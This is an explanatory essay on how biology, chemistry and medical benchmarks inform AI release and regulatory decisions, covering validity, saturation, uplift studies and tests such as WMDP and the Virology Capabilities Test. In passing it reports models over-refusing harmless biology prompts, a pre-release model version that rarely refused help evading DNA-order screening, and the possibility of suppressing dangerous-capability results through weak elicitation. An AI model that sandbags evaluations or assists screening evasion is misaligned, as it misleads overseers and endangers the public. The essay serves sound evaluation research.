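# Chemistry, biology and medicine benchmarks in AI governance: what they can and cannot establish

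## What the tests are and which decisions rest on them

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test what those models know and can do in biology, chemistry and medicine, as do outside research groups and government bodies. A model that can explain why an experiment failed is useful to a biologist, but the same knowledge might help someone make a weapon. A model that interprets a patient's history might help a doctor, if it is as good as its makers believe. The test results inform decisions about how tightly to guard a model, whether to release it and what the law should require.

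An evaluation is any structured test of a model, from a morning of questioning by a virologist to an experiment with hundreds of volunteers. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models to compare their scores. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning.

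Much of the appeal of these benchmarks is their low cost. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that builds such tests, writes in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large laboratory experiment with people costs millions. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and may be most useful where time, expertise or resources are short.

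Evaluators also have to decide whether to measure what a model can do or what it will do for a member of the public. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries to answer, so developers often run it before they add safeguards. A safeguard evaluation tests whether the model, or the filters around it, refuse harmful requests and allow harmless ones. BioTIER, a safeguard benchmark of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates, gives separate scores for refusing hazardous prompts and answering harmless ones. It needs both because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the hazardous prompts. A model's refusal behavior can also change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

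Confusing the two kinds of evaluation produces bad evidence. If a capability evaluation counts refusals as wrong answers, a model that refuses questions will score lower whether or not it knows the answers.

### One question, from answer to decision

In an invented, harmless example, a student tries to copy a stretch of DNA, a routine reaction in teaching laboratories, and gets no product. A second tube, with the same ingredients and in the same machine but with an older DNA sample, works normally. The model must choose why the first tube failed from four options: the enzyme had lost its activity, the machine never reached the right temperature, the new sample contains a residue that blocks the enzyme, or the stain that makes DNA visible did not work. Both tubes shared the enzyme, the machine and the stain, so the remaining explanation is the new sample. A model that picks that option earns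 one point.

Suppose the benchmark has 200 questions like this and the model gets 164 right, or 82%. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since a random choice among four options has a one in four chance of being right. If the model got 152 answers right without guessing and chose at random on the other 48, it would get 12 of those right on average, for the same total of 164. In that case it could answer 76% of the questions without guessing, but the published score would still be 82%.

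A score of 82% also doesn't mean much until people have tried the same questions. An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on those questions under stated conditions. For example, twenty molecular biologists, each working alone with a search engine and half an hour per question, might average 60%. They might reach 75% if each could consult a colleague, so the conditions should be reported with the score. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with a comparison to a human baseline.

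The developer then decides which safeguards the model needs. Its policy might be that a model that beats specialists at laboratory troubleshooting by ten points or more counts as able to help a beginner and must have stronger filters before release. This model scored 22 points above the specialists, so the developer adds the filters, even though no one has observed a beginner using the model.

### The chain of inferences

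Four inferences connect the student's empty tube to the developer's filters: from the answers to a score, from the score to an ability, from the ability to whether it helps a person, and from that help to harm or benefit in the world. Any of these inferences can fail even if the others hold.

Scoring can mark a correct answer wrong. Suppose the question had offered no options and the model had written that something left over from the extraction was stopping the enzyme. A program that searches for the word "inhibitor" would reject this answer. Exact matching is the most common way to score, and 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used it at least in part. Scoring problems are at least as serious in agentic benchmarks, where the model carries out a many-step task with tools instead of answering a question. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers five widely used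 agentic set-ups, and nobody had assessed the judging step in any of them in a way that would let a reader take a score of 82% as 82% of the intended ability.

Inferring ability from a score depends on construct validity, the degree to which the score measures the ability that evaluators say it measures. A score can overstate ability if the model chose the right option because right options in the benchmark tend to be the longest, or because the question was in its training data. The model may also know the textbook reasons for a failed reaction but be no help with a photograph of a real, smeared result. A score can also understate ability if evaluators prompt the model badly or leave out tools that a determined user would have. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and because it is rarely complete, SecureBio treats scores as typically a lower bound.

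Results also depend on the person using the AI. The benchmark question supplied the decisive fact, that the second tube worked. A real beginner may not mention it, or may never have run a second tube. She may distrust a correct answer, or accept it and spoil the next attempt with clumsy handling. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, experiments that test whether people do better with AI than with only other resources such as the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classifies these controlled studies separately from benchmarks because they measure what people achieve.

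Even real help may have little practical effect. Someone who rescues a failed reaction can get stuck at the next step of the project, and a hospital laboratory that repairs its reactions faster may not improve patients' treatment. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* looks at the tests of eight developers and finds that models quickly saturated the public benchmarks, scoring so high that the benchmarks stopped being informative, yet it remained uncertain what those scores meant for the risk. Even benchmarks of practical laboratory skill leave out much of what makes real work hard.

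If each of the four inferences had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time. This calculation assumes that each inference starts from what the previous one established. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this is often not the case. For example, one team might show that a model troubleshoots well, and another that students with an AI assistant complete more experiments. If the students had two years of training and used a different model with a search tool attached, both findings could be sound without supporting a claim about beginners using the first model. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

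How much of the chain has to hold depends on what the score is used for. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) follows a tradition in educational testing that judges validity by how a score is interpreted or used, and denies that a test is valid in itself. The 82% might be good enough for choosing between two models as a study aid but nowhere near good enough for licensing one to run a diagnostic laboratory.

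### Three kinds of decision

For years, few important decisions depended on these scores. Early tests of scientific and medical knowledge borrowed heavily from school and licensing exams, and people used them mainly to rank models. In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and a paper by outside researchers described tests in which people probed models for biological misuse. Purpose-built biology question sets followed in 2024, as did controlled studies by OpenAI, Meta and the research institute RAND, all of which appear in the Frontier Model Forum's list of public evaluations. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes models reaching and passing human experts on several biology benchmarks within two years, with one model matching the median virologist on the Virology Capabilities Test. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections than it had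 applied to any earlier model because, given the model's test results, the company could no longer rule out the need for them.

A developer made that decision, and developers now make such decisions under written policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy, or a rule, requires stronger safeguards. A safety framework is the published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with a published framework, nine of which set capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry has typical wording. A model crosses it if, compared with the tools people had in 2021, it can give novices meaningful help towards making known threats.

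That threshold concerns the help a model gives a person, but a benchmark only produces a score, so someone at the company has to judge what the score implies about that help. Outsiders can follow part of the reasoning in the system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests and safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) goes through a recent card with sixteen pages on biological capabilities. One of the card's exploratory tests has the model predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 results that the scientists had not yet shared publicly.

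An outside evaluator decides what to test in the time available and what to report. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found mixed changes in capability and no distinct leap. Its main finding concerned safeguards. An early version, with the surrounding filters disabled, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer, and a capability score could not have revealed it.

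One task for regulators is to write rules for developers. In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, developers define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, but they have considerable freedom in how they measure. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the policy research institute GovAI, warns that biological evaluations are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

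The other task is to decide whether to allow a particular medical product onto the market, which in the United States falls to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images. Its discussion paper suggests a competency-based approach, which AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* summarises as benchmarking outside the clinic and confirmation inside it. The approach is not yet binding. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still had to develop its policy.

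### Warning or proof of fitness

Developers treat a high score on a biology or chemistry misuse test as a warning that the model might help someone make a weapon, while companies selling medical products offer a high score on a medical test as proof that the product is fit for use.

The DNA question is relevant to both. Hospital laboratories copy DNA from patients' swabs to look for infections, and if staff mistake a blocked reaction for a negative result, an infected patient may go home untreated. A company could therefore sell the model to hospitals as a troubleshooting assistant and advertise its 82% score. Suppose that score is wrong by 22 points in either direction.

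| Error in the score | Consequence when the worry is misuse | Consequence when the claim is medical fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Too high: true ability 60%, score 82% | The developer adds filters it did not need, and biologists meet refusals | Hospitals rely on an assistant that is wrong far more often than they think |
| Too low: true ability 82%, score 60% | The model goes out without filters it needed | Hospitals do without a useful assistant |

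Evaluators call it a rule-out when they use a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a rule-in when they use a high score as evidence that a model has an ability that matters in the world. Misuse testing relies mostly on rule-outs. When a model's score rises, the developer loses its grounds for saying that the model is safe, even though the score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4. A medical claim needs a rule-in, which requires every step from the score through to the patient to hold. The benchmarks in common use were not designed to establish all of those steps. Mondaq's *FDA continues focus on AI fronts* reports the FDA's observation that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or static benchmarks, methods not designed to predict behaviour in real settings.

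SecureBio argues that wrongly ruling out a dangerous ability in biology is far more harmful than a false alarm, because it could lead to a catastrophe, so decision-makers will have to act with less certainty than they would want when approving a drug. That seems right for the most dangerous abilities, though false alarms also do harm. One model answered only 37% of harmless biology prompts on BioTIER, which makes it a poor tool for biologists.

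Developers benefit from low scores on misuse tests and high scores on medical tests. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation gets a low misuse score and can release its model at lower cost. SecureBio raises the possibility that a firm could suppress a model's results on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying ability kept growing. The seller of a medical assistant, by contrast, benefits when questions are easy or answers have leaked. An auditor would therefore try to raise the misuse score with better prompts and tools, and to lower the medical score with new cases from hospitals the seller did not choose.

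## Stating the claim that a score is meant to support

Before an auditor tries to push a score up or down, someone has to write out the claim that the score should support. A developer could use results from the invented benchmark of 200 questions about failed DNA reactions to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a model can't help a beginner repair a reaction, that it can, that it helps more than last year's model, or that it helps more than a rival's model.

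### Four claims

A low score can support a rule-out claim ("this model can't help") only if the test covers something a person would need from the model. Failing questions about how to fix failed DNA reactions is reassuring if nobody can finish the project without fixing a few, but not if there is an easy way around those reactions. The claim also depends on thorough elicitation, which means trying hard to get the model's best performance.

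Anthropic, for example, concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines the public evidence and points out that this evidence depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work, which makes them hard to repeat for every new model.

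A rule-in claim, that a model can help, needs evidence from outside the test, such as an uplift study, because success on written questions may not carry over to real people working with real materials.

Tracking progress over time requires the same questions, prompts, tools and scoring each time, which becomes difficult as models approach the maximum score on a test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Different benchmarks passed 90% at different times, so the set of tests that still separated models kept changing. SecureBio thinks evaluators can keep measurements continuous by giving some models both the old test and its successor. SecureBio's public dashboard covers more than three years, nine companies and over a dozen measures.

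A claim that one model ranks above another requires identical test conditions and a gap larger than chance would produce. The ranking should also hold under reasonable changes in scoring. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested whether rankings hold in this way on five safeguard benchmarks, which measure how readily models comply with harmful requests. They collected answers from 13 open models and scored every set of answers with each benchmark's method. In one set, 97% of answers were rated unsafe under the benchmark's own method and about 12% under another benchmark's. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but the rank of Meditron3, a medical model, varied across six positions. The same problem could affect any capability test in which one model grades another's free-text answers.

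Safeguards can also make a comparison misleading. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's filters screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for subjects including biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with answers from Opus 4.8.

### Kinds of validity

Construct validity covers several narrower questions, which Bean and colleagues take from psychological testing. ProtocolQA, a test of whether models can help with laboratory procedures, illustrates the general problem. It asks models to spot artificial errors inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI doubts that these errors resemble the ones people make, and points out that a real user could look up the correct protocol. A model might therefore be good at finding inserted errors but not much help in a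 laboratory.

A test has content validity if its questions cover what it is meant to measure. An exam for hospital doctors that covered diagnosis but not doses would lack it, however good the diagnosis questions were. According to *BioTIER* (2026), existing biosecurity benchmarks have similar problems. Many are small or narrow, and most don't distinguish catastrophic risks from research with both good and bad uses, or from harmless knowledge.

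Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results outside the test. The DNA benchmark would have predictive validity if students who worked with higher-scoring models repaired more of their reactions. Nobody can check this directly for weapons, because no ethical experiment would ask volunteers to make one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using harmless stand-in tasks and measuring how similar each one is to the task of concern. Researchers would have to show that the stand-ins predict results on tasks within a set range of similarity before extending a finding to less similar tasks. The paper suggests a minimum R² of 0.25, which means that the predictions account for a quarter of the variation in results. That is a fairly low threshold, and researchers would still have to use judgement to extend the finding from harmless tasks to the dangerous one.

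Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability give similar results. If two virology tests rank the same models in very different orders, at least one of them is probably measuring something other than knowledge of virology, or their designers mean different things by "knowledge of virology". Discriminant validity means that a test's results differ from those of tests of other abilities. If a virology test ranks models exactly as a mathematics test does, it may be measuring general ability, and a rise in the score would be poor evidence that models had improved at virology in particular.

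### How existing benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They narrowed these down with keywords, then with a language model, and finally by hand. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each of the 445 remaining benchmarks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

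These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also couldn't cover tests that biosecurity groups keep private. Still, a field in which almost half of papers offer no evidence of validity is unlikely to have got the difficult cases right.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, studied scores instead of papers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the broad concept it was supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or refusal. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on the answer format, then compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

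Two reasoning benchmarks often agreed with each other no more than they agreed with a knowledge benchmark, though they should agree more if the labels are meaningful. A single underlying ability predicted the answers to knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as two separate abilities did. Sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Some concepts did separate, however. For example, benchmarks of refusal and of over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their designers would have expected.

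Many safety benchmarks with the same label agreed only weakly, but weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which don't need to rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Capability benchmarks agreed strongly, but this may reflect general ability, which raises a model's score on almost everything and which the analysis did not remove. The study's eleven concepts did not include biology, but the result is still a reason to ask whether a model that improves on a test of "biological reasoning" has improved at biology in particular or just in general.

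People also misread safety benchmark scores as probabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass rates, and 81% covered only risks that their designers already knew about. A pass rate describes a model's responses to a chosen set of prompts, but the chance of harm also depends on how often people send such prompts. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%). After weighting by how common each kind of request is in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimated that the model would answer about one self-harm request and seven hateful requests in every 100,000 queries.

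### How much a score should change a decision-maker's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why the same test can support a rule-out but not a rule-in. In an invented example, a developer thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance its model gives dangerous help. On the test, 5% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones score low.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. Ten of the dangerous models and 480 of the harmless ones would score low, so the chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous is 10 in 490:

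(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.01 / 0.49 ≈ 2%

The other 190 dangerous models would score high, but so would 320 harmless ones. A high score therefore raises the probability that a model is dangerous only to 190 in 510, or about 37%.

Now suppose the evaluators elicit capabilities poorly, so that 40% of dangerous models score low. A low score then leaves a 14% chance that the model is dangerous, seven times as high as before. Readers could not tell from the score alone whether elicitation was good or poor.

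| Invented test | Dangerous models scoring low | Harmless models scoring low | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 5% | 60% | 2% | 37% |
| Weak elicitation | 40% | 60% | 14% | 27% |
| Saturated | 1% | 3% | 8% | 20% |

How well a test rules out danger depends mostly on how rarely dangerous models score low. Ruling danger in depends mostly on how rarely harmless models score high, so to make the well-run test good for this purpose, its designers would need harder or more realistic tasks that harmless models fail. If only 5% of harmless models scored high, a high score would raise the probability of danger to about 83%.

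### When every model scores high

The last row of the table describes a saturated test. Models have become so good at it that 99% of the dangerous ones and 97% of the harmless ones score high. A high score therefore leaves the developer's probability at 20%, where it started. A low score would still be informative, but hardly any model gets one, so the test can no longer support a rule-out. It can't support tracking or comparison either, because last year's model and the rival's model score high too.

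Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026) studied 60 widely used benchmarks to find out how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best that any model has achieved. If those scores are indistinguishable but low, they call it stagnation, because a better generation of models might spread the scores out again.

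Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models divided by the uncertainty in that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. If the top model scored 96% on the invented DNA benchmark and the fifth scored 94%, the index would be about 0.94. Of the 60 real benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

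That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so 200 questions count as about 14. If all 200 counted, the index for the DNA benchmark would fall to about 0.43, which is only moderate. When they varied such settings, many benchmarks changed category, but the order from most to least saturated stayed much the same. The "nearly half" figure is therefore less certain than the finding that older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated. The researchers found no sign that keeping questions secret reduces saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

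Saturation can help buyers. If every troubleshooting assistant on the market scores 98% on valid questions, a hospital can choose between them on price. But when models saturate a misuse test, developers can no longer point to a low score, which is the easiest way to show that a model is safe.

A saturated test may still provide some information. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. They found that many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones still separated models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that might matter for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks could hide those gains.

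In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), an AI judge compared pairs of models' correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. The prediction error was about 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline which assumed that each new model was as capable as the average earlier one. That baseline ignores progress, but three simpler methods of reading the transcripts did not clearly beat it. The method underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, when they appeared in early 2025. A developer worried about a sudden jump in ability would want to catch that kind of change. None of the benchmarks in the study tested biological misuse.

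### Whether the evidence is good enough

The Bayes example assumed that someone knows what a "dangerous" model is and how often such models score low. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that research on AI and biological weapons had not reached that point. They find the existing work speculative, immature in its methods and often not transparent. They call for a sound threat model (an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps AI would make easier) and a rigorous way to test it.

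Peppin and colleagues review four early studies of chatbots. One, with no more than a dozen students, had no comparison group using only the internet. Two larger ones, with 45 and 100 participants, had such a group and found no statistically significant advantage from AI. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants. All four concerned information and planning, which the reviewers regard as an early part of a long chain. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and the reviewers knew of no empirical study connecting better access to information with those later steps. They recommend analysing the whole chain, paying more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology, and not requiring developers to run assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. They conclude that the harm is a future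 risk rather than an immediate one, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

Some of this is out of date, because the studies used models from 2024 or earlier and SecureBio reports that leading models have since outscored human experts. Brent and McKelvey reached the opposite conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), the year after the review appeared. A study of 45 people can also easily miss a moderate effect, so the lack of a significant result does not show that there was no effect.

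The demand for a threat model is better justified, because estimating how often dangerous models score low requires specifying which kinds of help, given to which users, would count as dangerous. A model that is no use to a specialist might help a student a great deal, so the two cases need different tests.

SecureBio answers a related criticism, that benchmarks miss the real obstacles and only laboratory studies are good enough, by arguing that evidence comes in tiers. Theoretical arguments are the lowest tier. They take little effort to make and persuaded people to look into the problem, but they don't convince sceptics. Benchmarks and other tests of the model alone come next, followed by uplift studies with people working in laboratories. The most conclusive evidence would be an actual attack or near miss involving AI, and even then investigators might struggle to show that the attacker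 would have failed without it.

On this view, benchmarks resemble the test-tube experiments that come before a clinical trial. They are imperfect, but evaluators can run them on every new model, whereas researchers might manage a large uplift study only once a year. Before such a study is finished, developers may have released a better model. SecureBio therefore wants to find "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that rise and fall with what people achieve in the laboratory, much as vaccine researchers use antibody levels to estimate protection. If a trial showed that a model failed to help its users get past a common mistake, evaluators could check whether the model also fails a benchmark question about that mistake. If it does, they could put the question to every later model.

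This is a good reason to keep using benchmarks, but it doesn't make any particular benchmark informative. Cheap, repeatable tests are useful only if their results are connected to something that matters, and SecureBio itself says that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It considers only one uplift study so far, by the research group Active Site, to have been large enough, and a single trial is not much to calibrate a whole field of benchmarks against. The two sides are closer on this point than they look, since Peppin and colleagues also want research that connects a model's knowledge to what people can do with it.

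They differ more on who bears the burden of proof while that research is missing. Peppin and colleagues quote the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden on those who say there is a danger. SecureBio argues that a false rule-out is far worse than a false alarm, which shifts the burden toward those who say there is no danger. If a false rule-out is C times as bad as a false alarm, a developer minimizing its expected losses should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(C + 1).

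If a false rule-out and unnecessary safeguards are equally harmful, the threshold for adding safeguards is 50%, so the 37% probability after a high score in the invented example would not justify them. If a false rule-out is 20 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 5%. The developer should then add safeguards after a high score or after a low score with weak elicitation (14%), but can omit them after a low score on the well-run test (2%). The benchmark is useful in this second case because its result changes the decision.

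The harm a false alarm does depends on how precise the safeguards are. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update after which biology-related queries triggered about 85% fewer switches to a less capable model. Some of the queries that had triggered a switch were everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. More precise safeguards disrupt fewer harmless queries, so a developer needs less evidence of danger to justify them.

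A cheap, imperfect test is less able to rule out a danger when the possible catastrophe is worse. If a false rule-out is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for adding safeguards is about 1%. The developer should then add them even after a low score on the well-run test, so no result from that test could change the decision. A low score would be enough to justify not adding them only if fewer than about 2.4% of dangerous models scored low, instead of 5%.

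Running several tests can help, but how much depends on how independent they are. If two independent tests were each as good as the well-run one, low scores on both would bring the probability of danger down to about 0.2%. But two biology benchmarks are unlikely to be independent. Desai and colleagues found agreement between benchmarks with different labels, which suggests that many tests draw on the same underlying ability. And if evaluators use the same weak prompts for both tests, a dangerous model that scores low on one will probably score low on the other.

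## Choosing biology tests

To choose biology tests that are reasonably independent of one another, an evaluator has to look at what each one requires of a model. Some require it to recall facts. Others require it to diagnose a failed experiment, supply knowledge that few specialists have, interpret a raw laboratory image or run an analysis on a computer.

### Recall

The best-known recall test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions. It is a "proxy" because the questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive material. Researchers also use WMDP to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model.

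A low score on WMDP's biology questions is informative, because a model that gets the basic facts wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through an experiment. A high score shows much less, since many of the same facts are in textbooks. GPT-4 already answered more than four in five of the questions correctly when WMDP came out, so the test has never offered much reassurance about the leading models.

### Troubleshooting

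In July 2024 FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, released LAB-Bench, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories. Rodriques (2024) explained in *LAB-Bench* that most science tests measured knowledge, and that FutureHouse wanted to know whether models could do research tasks, such as finding information in papers and databases. One of the eight categories is ProtocolQA, the test with errors inserted into published procedures.

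A model with a high ProtocolQA score can find errors in a laboratory procedure, which would help a beginner who had made mistakes copying one. A low score is only weak reassurance, because users can look up the correct procedure. The test also doesn't cover experiments that fail even though the procedure is correct, which is a more common problem in laboratory work.

Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes an experiment, usually with a picture, and the model has to work out why it failed or choose the next step. The test covers virology methods that could serve both beneficial and harmful research. It leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

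SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team recruited virologists, partly at a scientific conference, to write the questions. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had almost six years on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identity. Finally, people without the expertise tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

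SecureBio calls the surviving questions "Google-proof", meaning that non-experts with a search engine didn't find the answers. The answers may still exist in writing, and SecureBio suspects that models piece them together from papers, online forums and patents. A high score may therefore reflect the breadth of a model's training data more than a virologist's intuition. This hardly matters to a developer worried about misuse, because a user who couldn't find the answer by searching can now get it by asking a model.

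### How the scoring and the expert comparison work

The VCT has an open-ended format and a multiple-response format, in which a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose the question about the student's empty tube offered five next steps: dilute the new DNA sample, clean it again, buy fresh enzyme, replace the stain, or repair the machine. The first two are right because something in the sample is blocking the enzyme. A model would get no credit if it chose only dilution, or if its choices included replacing the stain.

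This format makes lucky guesses rare. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five statements would get the question right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four options. The format also makes scores look low. If mistakes on different statements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets all five right only about 22% of the time, while someone who is correct 91% of the time gets all five right about 62% of the time. A nearly threefold difference in score can therefore come from a much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

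To make the human comparison fair, SecureBio gave each virologist questions from the areas they had named as their strengths. Nobody works on every kind of virus, so asking each virologist about all kinds would have made the human baseline low. The matching also let SecureBio compare a model with an individual virologist on the questions that virologist had answered.

In 2025 the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. Leading models had therefore outperformed the typical expert for more than a year before anyone published a test that could show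 it.

Experts did badly on questions written by experts partly because the scoring was all-or-nothing. SecureBio adds that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual specialists were worse at predicting that consensus than it had expected. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed the views of the whole field. That is plausible, but it also means the test compares a model with one virologist working alone, whereas in practice a virologist with a failed experiment would ask colleagues. SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and the key may have been wrong in some of them.

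A high VCT score shows that a model can give advice that several virologists would endorse, if the user describes the problem well. A model with a low score may still be useful to someone doing the work, because it can fail most questions while being right about most of the individual statements, and partly correct advice can be enough to restart a stalled experiment.

Readers also need to check which version of the test a developer used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found variations of the VCT in the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions, but tested its model only on the 107 that don't need an image. The original had 101 text-only questions, so the new version can't be just a subset of it. Experts scored 21.1% on Beam's text-only set, close to the original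 baseline, but a model's score on that set doesn't measure its ability to read images.

### Specialist knowledge

SecureBio has since written three text-only tests, which its *2025 in Review* describes as non-public. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) applies the VCT's approach to methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies it to work on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 open-ended questions about things that only a handful of people in the world know. Graders check each answer against a list of points it must include and points it must not.

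A high MBCT score suggests that a model could help a student with routine work, harmless or not. A high HPCT score is more worrying because the test covers pathogens themselves, and a low one would be good evidence for ruling out that kind of help. A high WCB score suggests that a model could help someone who is already an expert. A low WCB score is very weak evidence about whether it could help beginners, who rarely get far enough to need such rare knowledge.

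Comparing models with human experts gets harder when a test covers rarer knowledge. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on WCB in April 2026, the model beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### Raw laboratory data

Most troubleshooting questions clearly describe what happened, but in a laboratory someone first has to work that out from a smeared gel or a crowded dish. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which OpenAI published on 6 November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks, to test this skill. OpenAI argues that tests built from published figures can miss the ambiguity of everyday results because scientists choose those figures for their papers.

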